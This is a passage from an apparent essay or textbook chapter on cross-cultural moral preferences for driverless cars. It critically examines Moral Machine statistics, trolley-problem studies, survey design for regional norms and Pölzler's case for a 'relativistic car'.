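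| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Stronger preference for sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the United States | Answers less like American ones | 0.49 | 72 |

The two correlations with individualism matter most for a car designed to protect the most people. Individualist cultures emphasise the distinct value of each person, and Awad and colleagues suggest that this makes their members care more about how many people are saved. Collectivist cultures emphasise respect for older people more, which would explain a weaker preference for saving the young. The researchers thought this difference could become an important obstacle to a universal ethics for machines.

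All these correlations are moderate or weak. Squaring a correlation shows roughly how much variation two rankings share. This is about 25% for individualism and the preference for saving more people, but only 9% for the rule of law and the preference for saving people who are crossing legally. The strength of a country's rule of law is therefore a poor guide to how its people would want a car to treat jaywalkers.

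The correlations do not establish causes either, and the researchers did not try to identify any. They offer two possible explanations for the link with economic inequality. People who see unequal treatment every day may come to accept it, or egalitarian beliefs may reduce both inequality in society and bias against the homeless person in the game. Some of the relationships remained when the researchers controlled for other national characteristics, but they could control only for characteristics that had been measured. Neighbouring countries also share history, religion and language, so the 98 countries provide much less independent evidence than 98 unrelated countries would.

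### Differences of direction and differences of strength

Two countries differ in direction if people in one prefer to spare the young while people in the other prefer to spare the old. They differ in strength if people in both prefer to spare the young, but do so more consistently in one. A single worldwide rule is much harder to defend when countries differ in direction than when they differ only in strength.

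In the Moral Machine experiment, countries rarely differed in the direction of their preferences. Ng and Kasneci (2026) analysed the experiment's public data in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* and found that respondents in all 130 countries, on average, favoured sparing more people, the young and those of higher status. Nearly every country also favoured sparing women, although this was one of the weaker preferences.

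The experiment's website can easily give a different impression, because it shows rescaled scores for 117 countries:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{country's AMCE} - \text{lowest AMCE}}{\text{highest AMCE} - \text{lowest AMCE}}$$

The country with the weakest preference always gets 0, and the one with the strongest always gets 1. Ng and Kasneci list these scores for four countries:

| Preference | USA | Mexico | China | Japan |
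|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Sparing higher status | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Japanese participants, like those in other countries, preferred to spare more people. Japan's raw AMCE for this preference was 0.374, which means that its participants spared the larger group in about 69% of number dilemmas. Japan's score in the first row is zero because this was the weakest such preference in the sample.

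The rescaling also magnifies the distance between countries. If the highest AMCE for sparing more people were 0.60, an invented but plausible figure, the American score of 0.68 would correspond to an AMCE of:

$$0.374 + 0.68 \times (0.60 - 0.374) \approx 0.53$$

American participants would then have spared the larger group about 76% of the time. The gap of 7 or 8 percentage points between the United States and Japan is real, but scores of 0.68 and 0.00 make it look as if the two countries have opposing moral systems.

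Rescaled scores also can't be compared between rows, because each row has its own lowest and highest values. For example, China's scores of 0.21 for numbers and 0.10 for youth do not show that Chinese participants cared more about numbers than about youth.

The scores also depend heavily on the most extreme countries. When Ng and Kasneci recalculated the age scores with all 130 countries, some changed by as much as 0.12 because two small territories, Guernsey and Réunion, had the strongest preferences for the young. Chance may have contributed to results like these. If 101 people each completed one session, they would make only about 200 decisions on any one of the six main attributes, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 0.12 either way on the AMCE. That is more than half the gap between the highest and lowest countries in the example above.

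### Trolley problems in 42 countries

Preferring to spare more people is different from being willing to cause a death to save them. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, studied this willingness with three traditional trolley problems on the Moral Machine website. They analysed answers from 70,000 people in countries where at least 200 had responded to all three.

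In Switch, a man can divert a runaway railway wagon from five people onto a side track with one person on it, much as in Foot's tram case. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the wagon saves them only because it hits the one person and stops. In Footbridge, the man has to push a large person off a bridge into the wagon's path to save the five.

In every country, participants were most willing to sacrifice the one person in Switch (81% on average across countries), less willing in Loop (72%) and least willing in Footbridge (51%). The drop from Switch to Loop was small and seemed similar everywhere, since the differences between countries shrank as samples got larger. The drop from Loop to Footbridge was about twice as large, and it varied more among the countries with large samples, as we would expect from a real cultural difference.

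Acceptance of pushing the man in Footbridge averaged 51% but varied a lot between countries, so it's very likely that most participants in some countries would push him while most in others would not. When opinion is close to evenly split, even a small difference in the level of support can change which side has the majority.

Awad and colleagues found that people were less accepting of sacrificing one person to save several in countries with low relational mobility, where people have few opportunities to replace their friends and partners. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated with acceptance at 0.67 for the Switch dilemma, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. These correlations remained after the researchers controlled for individualism, religiosity and national income.

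The proposed explanation is that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, and that losing someone's trust does more harm where relationships are hard to replace. This is plausible, but experiments had shown the loss of trust only in Western societies with high relational mobility. The pattern also came mostly from a few Asian countries. Among them, the correlation for Loop was 0.83, but its confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.98.

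In the same data, Americans were among the Western participants most willing to sacrifice one person, while people in China and Japan were among the least willing in Asia. Studies that compare the United States with China or Japan have therefore probably exaggerated the difference between West and East.

A lower rate of sacrifice also doesn't show that people care less about saving lives. Gawronski and Ng point out in *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) that saving the most people in a standard trolley problem always means taking action and breaking a rule against killing. Someone who refuses may care less about numbers, care more about the rule or simply prefer not to intervene. To separate these motives, researchers can add cases in which inaction saves more people. In one, a man is about to fall in front of the trolley, and the participant could grab his arm. If the participant does nothing,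 the man's body will stop the trolley and save the people further down the track.

The Moral Machine partly avoids this problem, because staying on course was as likely to spare the larger group as swerving. Japan's low ranking on numbers therefore can't just be a preference for inaction misread as a preference for saving fewer people. But participants who always let the car drive straight on would still have pulled their country's AMCE for numbers towards zero.

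### What people would do and what they think others accept

A regional moral norm could differ from what individuals say they would do. Jiang and Harvey (2025) measured both among 94 English and 94 Chinese participants in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*. Each person read two versions of the Switch problem and two of Footbridge. In one version of each, the people on the tracks would die, and in the other they would suffer severe but temporary injuries. For each version, participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find the sacrifice morally acceptable, then how likely they themselves would be to carry it out, from 0 to 100%.

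Both groups were more willing to flip a switch than to push someone, and whether death or injury was at stake made no detectable difference in either group. Both also expected others to accept the sacrifice more readily than they would carry it out themselves.

English participants were more likely to say they would act, but the difference was fairly small (about 0.28 standard deviations) and limited to the Switch problem. The groups did not differ significantly in how acceptable they thought others would find the sacrifice.

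Jiang and Harvey suggest that Chinese participants gave more weight to the people who would disapprove of them. They describe this as speculative, and the statistical evidence for it is weak. The contrast between the two kinds of judgement only just reached significance (p = 0.042), and the overall difference between the groups did not (p = 0.075). The Chinese participants were also 13 years younger on average. With only 94 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest difference in perceived acceptability.

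If the explanation is right, someone who hesitates to flip a switch because neighbours might blame them doesn't have that reason to object when a car's software makes the choice. A company that took people's reluctance to act themselves as evidence of how they want cars to behave could therefore program a regional difference that local people don't want.

### When local opinion would conflict with saving the most people

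If everyone prefers to save more people, a car that minimises expected deaths will match local opinion when the groups differ only in size. Conflicts arise when local people would favour the smaller group because of another attribute.

Two regions can both prefer to spare children over older people and larger groups over smaller ones, yet disagree about a particular crash because the strength of these preferences differs. Suppose people in region A give one child the same weight as 2.5 older people, while people in region B give one child the same weight as 1.5. Both regions would want a car to spare one child over one older person, and three older people over one child. But if the choice is between one child and two older people, region A would want the car to spare the child, and region B would want it to spare the two older people.

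A car that minimises expected deaths gives everyone a weight of 1. If the risks are equal, it would spare the two older people in both regions, against opinion in region A. Minimising deaths would not decide between one child and one older person. Following local opinion in that case would cause no additional deaths, although German guidelines would still forbid the car to choose by age.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) uses a similar case, with one young person and three older ones, to argue that people from different cultures may make different trade-offs. The Moral Machine results make this likely, but their average marginal component effects (AMCEs) can't show how many older people would have to be at risk before participants in each country chose to save them over one young person. Neither the age dilemmas nor the number dilemmas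 asked participants to weigh youth against numbers. In the age dilemmas, the two groups were the same size, and in the number dilemmas, one group was a copy of the other with extra characters.

The rescaled scores allow a few cautious predictions, assuming that people roughly add together their preferences for saving more people and for saving the young. Mexican participants should be slightly more inclined than Americans to spare one child over two older people, because they had a stronger preference for the young and a weaker one for numbers. For the same reasons, Japanese participants should be more inclined to do so than Chinese participants. The prediction for Japan and the United States is unclear, because Japanese participants cared less than Americans about numbers, which makes sparing the child more likely, but also less about youth, which makes it less likely.

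Each session included one random dilemma, which could set any group against any other. These dilemmas produced about one decision in 13, or roughly 3 million of the 39.61 million, and could be a starting point for better predictions. The largest countries should have enough of these decisions to estimate how many older people their participants would sacrifice for a child.

Jaywalking creates similar conflicts. Suppose a car must hit either one person crossing on green or two people crossing on red. Minimising expected deaths means hitting the person who obeyed the signal. People in countries with a strong rule of law would probably find this somewhat harder to accept, since participants there had less sympathy for jaywalkers, but the correlation is too weak to predict opinion in any particular country.

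Conflicts between passengers and pedestrians cause the most concern among potential buyers, but the Moral Machine found only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians, and it was about the same in all three clusters. Companies therefore have little reason to make their cars treat passengers differently in each of these broad regions.

### Newer studies of driverless cars

Researchers have since used the three clusters to choose countries to compare. For *Trust in Moral Machines*, Teychenié, Cloarec and Meyer-Waarden (2026) recruited 300 people each in the United States, Mexico and China. They randomly assigned participants to eight conditions, which varied how automated the car was, whether it protected itself or followed a utilitarian rule, and how severe the accident was. Participants then rated how much they trusted the car's performance. These ratings are more direct evidence of whether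 people would use such a car than of whom it should spare. One country is also limited evidence about a whole cluster, since people in China and Japan, both in the Eastern cluster, differ noticeably in how much weight they give to the number and age of those at risk.

Judgements seem to differ less between countries when the question is about everyday risk. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries how a car should distribute risk in ordinary traffic. The vast majority of participants in every country wanted the car to consider how severe an accident would be, not just how probable it was. They balanced probability and severity in much the same way everywhere. Participants in all eight countries gave cyclists no more protection than their greater vulnerability justified.

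The social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues had found in the United States was also absent in all eight countries. People may protect themselves less when considering small risks than when imagining their own certain death. Krügel and Uhl conclude that a global consensus would be easier to reach on managing risk than on crashes.

The result comes from only eight countries, far fewer than 130, and people in different countries who agree about probability and severity may still disagree about age or jaywalking. But if the result holds in more countries, the part of the cost function that affects the most people would need the least regional adjustment.

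## When a survey result counts as a regional moral norm

Suppose a survey finds that 58% of people in some country would rather a driverless car hit an older person than a child. A company that wants to respect local morality can't tell from this number whether it has found a moral norm. People could have given the same answers out of personal taste, or because the survey didn't offer an option they liked better.

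A regional moral norm is a moral belief about how to treat road users that prevails in a country or region and differs from the belief that prevails elsewhere. Moral Machine participants in every country preferred, on average, to spare more people, so that preference, even if it is a moral norm, isn't a regional one. A difference in how strongly people hold a preference matters only if it leads people in two regions to want the car to act differently in the same crash, as in the example of one child and two older people.

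Someone who wants cars to spare cats before dogs has a personal taste, and probably wouldn't think people who disagree are doing anything wrong. Driving on the left is a convention, since the British would have no moral complaint about driving on the right if everyone switched at once. A law may also differ from what people believe. German guidelines forbid cars from choosing whom to spare by age, but that doesn't show that most Germans think cars should ignore age.

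Researchers are most likely to confuse a norm with a statistical average. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), which uses Moral Machine data, treats a group's norms as a statistical starting point for guessing what any one member prefers. This is useful for prediction, but the average may be a view that no one in the group holds. For example, if half of a group thinks a child should count as much as one older person and the other half thinks as much as three, the average is two.

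Even a real norm is only a fact about what people believe. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) questions whether any method of adding up preferences can establish what is ethical from such facts. A company that finds a norm would therefore still need a reason to follow it.

### Which people make up the region

In *The Relativistic Car* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Pölzler examines what a company would have to find out to build a car that follows the majority's moral beliefs wherever it is driving. He points out that "society", "majority", "moral" and "belief" are all ambiguous.

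A society could be as large as one of the Moral Machine's clusters or as small as Bavaria or South Carolina. Pölzler notes that if the clusters count as societies, a car might need only two settings for how much to favour the young, one for the Eastern cluster and one for everywhere else. It might need thousands of settings if societies are defined as smaller regions.

The choice of unit can also change the result. In an invented country, 30% of people live in the north, where 80% believe that a car should spare one child over two older people. The other 70% live in the south, where 40% believe this. National support is:

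$$0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.40 = 52\%$$

A majority in a national survey would favor sparing the child, although most people in the south, where most of the population lives, disagree. Separate settings for north and south would solve this, but people in southern cities may also disagree with people in southern villages, and the company can't determine from the survey when to stop dividing the country into smaller regions.

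Generations are harder to separate because they share the same streets. Suppose 70% of an older generation and 40% of a younger one believe that cars should ignore age. If the generations are the same size, 55% of people believe this. Once the younger generation makes up 70% of the population, only 49% do, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Real surveys show how much people within a country can disagree. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. The survey asked how worried people were that machines and AI would take over many jobs, how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car, and how comfortable they would be if a robot operated on them. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in answers lay between countries:

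$$\text{share between countries} = \frac{\text{variation between countries}}{\text{variation between countries} + \text{variation within countries}}$$

The share of variation in opinion that lies between countries would be 0% if every country had the same mix of opinions, and 100% if people disagreed only with people in other countries. It was about 5% to 7%, so more than 93% of the variation was among people in the same country.

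Countries can still differ widely. About 43% of people in Finland were worried about jobs, compared with 82% in the Philippines. The share of variation between countries is only 5% to 7% because both countries have many people on each side, so nationality is a poor guide to what any one person thinks. But a car's setting applies to a whole place, so a company should give more weight to the national percentages than to that share. It should also expect any national setting to go against the beliefs of many people who live there.

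Bautista and colleagues measured worry and comfort, not people's views on whom a car should spare in a crash. Those moral views could vary either more or less between countries than worry and comfort do. Attitudes to one use of AI don't reliably predict attitudes to another. For example, Americans were more uncomfortable than average about driverless cars but close to average on robotic surgery.

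### How large a majority has to be

Pölzler asks whether a simple majority is enough to establish a norm. A bare majority seems too little. If 51% of people hold a belief, a slightly different sample could put the other side ahead, and a car that changed its behaviour because of the result would be following sampling error. The threshold should arguably also be higher when acting on the belief would put the people who reject it at greater risk, for example when a younger majority favours a rule that would endanger older people.

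Majorities can also want conflicting things. Most people in a city might believe that a car should never drive too fast to stop for a child, and most might also believe that it shouldn't hold up traffic. A car on a narrow street lined with parked vans can't meet both demands.

The Moral Machine's AMCEs don't show what the majority believes. Suppose 60% of people lean slightly towards the old and spare them in six out of ten age dilemmas, while the other 40% always spare the young. Together they spare the young this often:

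$$0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.40 \times 1 = 64\%$$

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) for youth is then 0.28, although most people favour the old. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) warn in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference even when every participant answers rationally.

*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections* defends the AMCE as a measure of how much an attribute changes a candidate's expected share of the vote, which is useful to know about an election. In a crash survey, the AMCE measures how much more often respondents spare a group because it is younger, not how many people believe that cars should favour the young. The Moral Machine's individual answers are public, so researchers could try to count those people. But each session had only two age dilemmas,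 too few to show much about what any one participant believes.

### Moral beliefs and first reactions

Participants in the Moral Machine tended to spare people who were crossing legally. Some may have believed that people who knowingly take a risk have a weaker claim to protection, which is a moral belief. Others may have wanted cars to enforce the law, or may live where drivers don't usually stop for jaywalkers.

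Psychologists often separate moral beliefs from conventional ones by asking whether an act would still be wrong if the local rules allowed it. A survey could ask whether a car should still favour a person crossing on green over one crossing on red in a city where both are legal. Respondents who changed their answer for that city were probably thinking about the rule rather than what the two people deserved.

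Pölzler points out that philosophers disagree about what makes a belief moral, including whether it has to be about harm. In some cultures, people consider respect for elders a moral duty. A researcher who counted only beliefs about harm would leave out this duty, and might then find that regions agree only because the definition excluded what they disagreed about.

The word "belief" can mean anything from a gut reaction to a conclusion reached after careful thought. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how stable people's moral answers are by asking which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeating some cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, people gave the same answer about 99% of the time in easy cases, but departed from their own usual answer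 12% to 14% of the time in three controversial cases. Answers were less stable when people found the case difficult.

Random changes like these would usually shrink a majority rather than reverse it. If 60% of people favour one option and everyone gives the opposite answer 14% of the time, a survey will find about 57% support. The problem is bigger when thinking moves people in one direction, as the veil-of-ignorance exercise did when it made participants more willing to approve of minimising deaths. For car software, the considered belief seems more relevant. A driver in an emergency has to rely on a first reaction, but a company chooses its settings months or years in advance and has time to think.

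### What crash surveys can show

Respondents to the Moral Machine's background survey were mostly male, college-educated and in their 20s or 30s. To see whether this mattered, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American participants to match the US population by age, sex, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the preference between passengers and pedestrians, which was already one of the weakest.

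That is reassuring about the United States, but reweighting can't correct for whatever makes someone seek out a game about fatal crashes. In countries where fewer people are online, players probably resemble the rest of the population less, so some of the differences between countries may come from who played. Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat their data as the final word. They also argued that the sample was close to the tech-savvy people likely to use driverless cars first. That may be true, but the cars could also hit pedestrians who don't belong to that group.

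The game treated every death as certain, and it also left no doubt about who the characters were. A real car's software might assign only a 70% probability to a shape in the road being a child. Someone who would spare a child over an adult could reasonably object to a car that acted on that guess.

Pölzler adds that people may not have clear intuitions about such extreme cases, and may find them unrealistic or even funny. Participants in the Moral Machine might also have answered a different question from the one that matters to a developer. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) objects that the trolley format asks what one driver ought to do and then makes the answer a rule for every vehicle. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) raises a similar doubt about judging artificial agents one car at a time. Scale makes a moral difference. People could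 forgive one driver who made a split-second choice to swerve towards a man to avoid a woman, but still reject that choice as a rule for a million cars, because it would make walking more dangerous for men.

### Letting people choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine gave participants no way to say that a car should ignore age, sex or status. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that this omission explained the Moral Machine's finding that people wanted cars to treat lives unequally.

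For their main study, they recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, roughly matching each population by age, sex and ethnicity. Excluding people who failed attention checks left 2,352. They asked 1,129 of these to choose between two policies on each of eight questions, such as whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat both groups equally.

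When people had to choose which group to save, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results, and 87.7% chose women over men. Among those who could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9% did so for women and men, and about 80% did so for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

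A second study, of 843 Americans, reworded the equal option to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted them to favour people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, while the other also considered personal characteristics such as age, sex and status. Most (89.9%) chose the first car. This is weak evidence about views on age alone, because neither car suited people who wanted to favour children but not the rich.

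In their reply to this article, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the main study mentioned killing in the two unequal options but not in the equal one. They argued that describing the equal option as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have been just as accurate and much less attractive. They also noted that in the second study, where the equal option did mention killing, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

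They then reported unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After the 13 dilemmas, users could adjust nine sliders to show how much each attribute should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally remained strong. The most common setting for sex, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and staying on course was equality, which matches the weak preferences in the original results. The slider and dilemma results clearly differed only on social status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider.

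The sliders may have drawn users towards their earlier answers, because each one started at an estimate of the user's preference from the dilemmas they had just completed. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only the sliders that users had moved, but the starting position may still have influenced those answers if users didn't move the sliders far.

Both teams therefore found that most people want cars to ignore sex, fitness and status when the survey gives them that option. The teams still disagree about age. Awad and colleagues accept that the two methods may be measuring different parts of inconsistent, unsettled preferences, which seems quite likely for a choice that hardly anyone has had to think about.

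This weakens some of the evidence for regional norms. The preference for sparing high-status people was strongest in the Southern cluster, but that may reflect a regional difference in bias rather than in what people think is right. The slider results combine users from all countries, and Bigman and Gray surveyed only two countries, so neither source can show whether equal treatment is as popular in Mexico or Japan.

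### Why an AMCE is not an exchange rate

Suppose a company is satisfied that people in a region want cars to favour children, and a developer has to decide how much weight a child gets in the cost function. The worldwide AMCE for youth, 0.49, looks as if it could supply the number. One way to use it is to add it to 1, so that a child counts as much as 1.49 older people. Another is to divide how often participants spared the young by how often they spared the old:

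$$\frac{74.5\%}{25.5\%} \approx 2.9$$

If one child is on one path and two older people are on the other, all facing the same risk, a car using the first weight spares the older people and a car using the second spares the child. Neither weight is justified, because an average marginal component effect (AMCE) measures how often people favour the young, not how many older people they would sacrifice for a child.

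Two regions could have the same AMCE and need very different weights. If everyone in one region thinks a child counts as much as 1.2 older people, and everyone in another thinks a child counts as much as five, people in both will always spare the children when the groups are the same size, so both regions will have an AMCE of 1.

An AMCE also depends on how often each kind of dilemma comes up. Suppose that being young raises a group's chance of survival by 0.8 when everyone is crossing legally, but by only 0.2 when someone is jaywalking. If the two kinds of dilemma are equally common, the AMCE is 0.50. If nine in ten dilemmas involve only legal crossings, it's 0.74, even though nobody's beliefs have changed.

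The same caution applies outside driving. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hiring systems. Involving a human raised the chance that people chose a system by 27.2 percentage points, and cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points. The researchers say that such comparisons put effects on a common scale but don't show how much of one feature people would trade for another.

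### The evidence a designer would need

A company that suspects a regional norm in favour of children should first decide which population it means and how much support would count as a norm, so that it can't change either after seeing the results. It would then need a representative sample of everyone who uses the roads there, including people who will never ride in its cars. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the company wanted the same precision for each part of the country or each generation, it would need about 1,000 people from each.

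To find an exchange rate, the company would have to ask participants for one directly. It could set one child against one older person, then two, three and five, and record the number at which each participant switches. Some versions should give probabilities instead of certain deaths, and some should include the chance that the car misidentifies who is a child. Participants should know that they are choosing a rule for every car in the region, and should be able to choose equal treatment. The company should test several wordings of that option, because a belief that disappears when the word "kill" moves from one answer to another is not stable enough to program into a car.

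The survey should also ask people for their reasons and whether their answers would change if the law or local habits changed. Asking the same people again a few weeks later, after they have heard the arguments on both sides, would help separate considered beliefs from first reactions. The company should repeat the survey with new samples as driverless cars become familiar, because Pölzler expects beliefs to change most in the early years.

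Finally, the company would have to ask the same questions in other regions. If most people there give the same answers, the norm it found isn't regional, and the company has no reason to give its cars a local setting.

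## Whether the right behaviour for a car depends on where it drives

A company that found a real regional norm would still have to decide whether its cars should follow it. One reason to follow it would be that the norm makes the behaviour right in that region. This reason comes from moral relativism, the view that the truth of a moral judgement depends on the beliefs or practices of a group, such as a society. Moral universalists think that a moral judgement is true or false for everyone, whatever their society believes. Both are positions in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and what could make them true.

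Pölzler notes that almost everyone who writes about the ethics of driverless car crashes assumes universalism. He asks how a car would behave if its developers assumed relativism instead, and calls it the "relativistic car".

### The boy, the adult and the border

Pölzler's main example comes from the Moral Machine. A car's brakes fail as it approaches a crossing. It can stay on course and kill a boy who is crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill an adult who is crossing legally. One person dies either way, so minimising expected deaths doesn't favour either path. According to Pölzler, the law in 2021 didn't settle the choice either, even in Phoenix, where cars had been running without a driver for more than a year.

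Most people care both about sparing the young and about sparing those who obey the signal, and what they want the car to do depends on which they care about more. Suppose people on one side of a border think that being young doubles someone's claim to be spared, and that crossing legally multiplies it by 1.5. The boy crossing against the signal then has a claim of 2 and the adult crossing legally has a claim of 1.5, so the car should spare the boy. If people on the other side agree about the signal but think youth multiplies the claim by only 1.2, the car should spare the adult there.

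These numbers are invented, but Pölzler suggests that something similar might happen at the border between Russia and China. Russia is in the Moral Machine's Western cluster and China is in the Eastern one, where the preference for sparing the young was weaker. A relativistic car that drove from Russia into China would therefore give less weight to sparing the boy, and more again on the way back.

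If driverless cars followed local moral norms, a car's location alone would determine which norms applied. The beliefs of the manufacturer's society wouldn't count, and owners couldn't choose their own setting. The car would follow what local people believe is right, which may differ from how they drive.

A rule based on location also has a practical advantage. Esposito (2019) imagines a Chinese-made car in the United States that is about to collide with an American one, and asks which car's ethical settings should prevail. If both cars used the American setting, they wouldn't conflict. Pölzler points out that a crash involving several cars can kill more people if the cars follow different rules.

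The argument for the relativistic car has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Societies differ in their dominant beliefs about what a car should do in a crash.
2. What is right depends on the beliefs of the society that the crash affects.
3. A car should therefore follow the dominant beliefs of the society where it is driving.

Pölzler doesn't endorse the conclusion. He thinks nobody knows whether relativism is true, and that developers should therefore consider the relativistic car.

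### Do societies disagree about crashes?

The first premise is true in a modest form, since Moral Machine participants from different countries differed mainly in how strongly they held shared preferences. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) cites work by Shalom Schwartz that found the same pattern in moral values generally, with cultures holding much the same values but ranking them differently.

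A different ranking of values is enough to change what people want in the case of the boy and the adult. The ranking doesn't matter when a child and an adult are both crossing legally, because people in both China and Russia would, on average, spare the child. So the relativistic car would behave differently in the two countries only in crashes where two widely shared values conflict.

Some of these differences may not be moral disagreements. Two societies can share a moral value and apply it differently because their circumstances differ, an objection Christopher Gowans describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised June 2026). Suppose people in two cities believe that anyone who knowingly takes a risk has a weaker claim to protection. In one city, the crossing signals work and pedestrians obey them. In the other, half the signals are broken and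 everyone crosses when there is a gap in the traffic. People in the second city would blame the boy less, and a survey would record a regional difference, although both cities accept the same principle.

### Does local belief make an action right?

The second premise is the relativist one. The best-known argument for relativism starts from the fact that cultures disagree about morality. If the same moral truths held for everyone, at least one entire culture would be wrong in each disagreement. Relativists find it hard to believe that so many people could be so wrong, and think it more likely that each culture has its own moral truth.

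Entire cultures seem to have been wrong about moral questions. The prevailing standards in much of the United States before the Civil War permitted slavery, and hardly anyone now thinks that this made it right. Universalists can attribute the mistake to prejudice and self-interest. Relativists can reply that abolitionists appealed to values that Americans already held, so slavery was wrong even by the society's own deeper standards. Gowans doubts that every case of moral progress fits this pattern.

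The boy and the adult are a better case for relativism than slavery is, because people who disagree about them can know all the same facts, and few have anything to gain from either answer. But nihilism and universalism could also explain why neither side seems mistaken. Nihilism is the view that no moral judgement is true. If universalism is correct, it may be true for everyone that either choice is permissible, and the two societies merely prefer different acceptable options.

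Pölzler's other argument for relativism is based on how ordinary people understand morality. Researchers usually study this by describing two people who disagree about a moral question and asking whether at most one of them can be correct. In a study by Pölzler and Jennifer Wright, many more participants thought both sides could be right than thought only one could. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found that people were less inclined to say that at most one side could be correct as the cultural distance between the two sides became more obvious. Pölzler argues that if people ordinarily use "right" to mean something like "right by our standards", a theory of morality should take that into account.

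The wider evidence is more mixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people give universalist answers, and they are more likely to do so about robbery than about abortion, and about issues on which they think most people agree. Someone could easily be a relativist about whether to spare the boy and a universalist about whether a car may choose its victims by race. If philosophers should follow ordinary opinion here, they should probably conclude that relativism is true of only some moral questions.

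Relativism alone does not establish the second premise either. In the two main versions of the view, the standards that count are either those of the people judging an action (appraiser relativism) or those of the people performing it (agent relativism). Pölzler adopts appraiser relativism and says that the relevant appraisers are the people in the place where the car drives, because their lives depend on its programming.

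But a German engineer who decides how a car should treat the boy in China is also making a moral judgement, and appraiser relativism would ordinarily assess it by German standards. Agent relativism would too, since the engineer and the company are the ones acting. To conclude that Chinese standards apply, Pölzler has to add that the people a decision affects should take priority over the people who make it. That moral principle is plausible, but he applies it to every society, and a universalist could accept it without accepting relativism.

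### From what people prefer to what is right

A company can't avoid the metaethics by programming its cars to follow a survey, because facts alone can't establish what anyone ought to do. Tae Wan Kim, Thomas Donaldson and John Hooker make this point in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, noting that the fact that few people are honest doesn't imply that dishonesty is ethical. Likewise, the fact that most people in a region would spare the adult doesn't imply that a car ought to do so.

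The company could add a premise, for example that machines ought to reflect the values people actually hold. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject this premise because people often behave badly, and some societies have condoned slavery and racism. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay, which learned to converse by imitating Twitter users, after it began repeating their racist and misogynistic messages. A robotic wheelchair that imitated pedestrians learned to keep to the right, but it might have learned to jostle people on a crowded New York street. Choosing which people a machine should imitate already requires a judgement about good behaviour.

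The Moral Machine's dilemmas left out race and ethnicity, so a car based on its results wouldn't discriminate on those grounds. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker point out that leaving them out was itself an ethical choice and made the results a less accurate record of what people in each culture value. A developer who excludes racial bias because it is wrong has no obvious reason to accept other preferences without asking whether they are wrong too.

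Some researchers now use the Moral Machine's results as a standard for other machines. Ng and Kasneci adapted three of its preferences to test how robots controlled by language models allocate help, and compared the robots' choices with each country's preferences instead of with one universal norm. This is a good way to find out whether a robot's choices resemble local opinion, but it can't establish that those choices are ethical.

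Relativists can answer the objection with the premise that whatever a society believes to be right is right in that society. If that premise is true, a good enough survey does show what a car ought to do there. David Velleman, a philosopher who defends relativism, explains in LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism* that relativists can't just deny that there is a universal morality. They also have to show that being wrong for a particular people is a way of being morally wrong, just as being tall for a particular people is a way of being physically tall. Unless they show this, "right in China" would mean only that most people in China approve, and a company could reasonably ask why it should care.

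### Majorities that discriminate

If most people in a society believed that cars should always save white people before people of colour, the simple relativism in the second premise would imply that cars there morally ought to do so. Many people would reject relativism for this reason alone.

Pölzler thinks the best reply is to limit relativism, as the philosopher David Wong does. Wong (2023) argues in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* that more than one morality is true, but not all are. In his view, moralities exist to help people cooperate and individuals live well. Since people everywhere have similar needs and a fair amount of self-interest, any morality that does this must meet some universal requirements, such as reciprocity, which means returning good for good. Within these limits, societies can rank their values differently, and each ranking can be true for the society that holds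 it.

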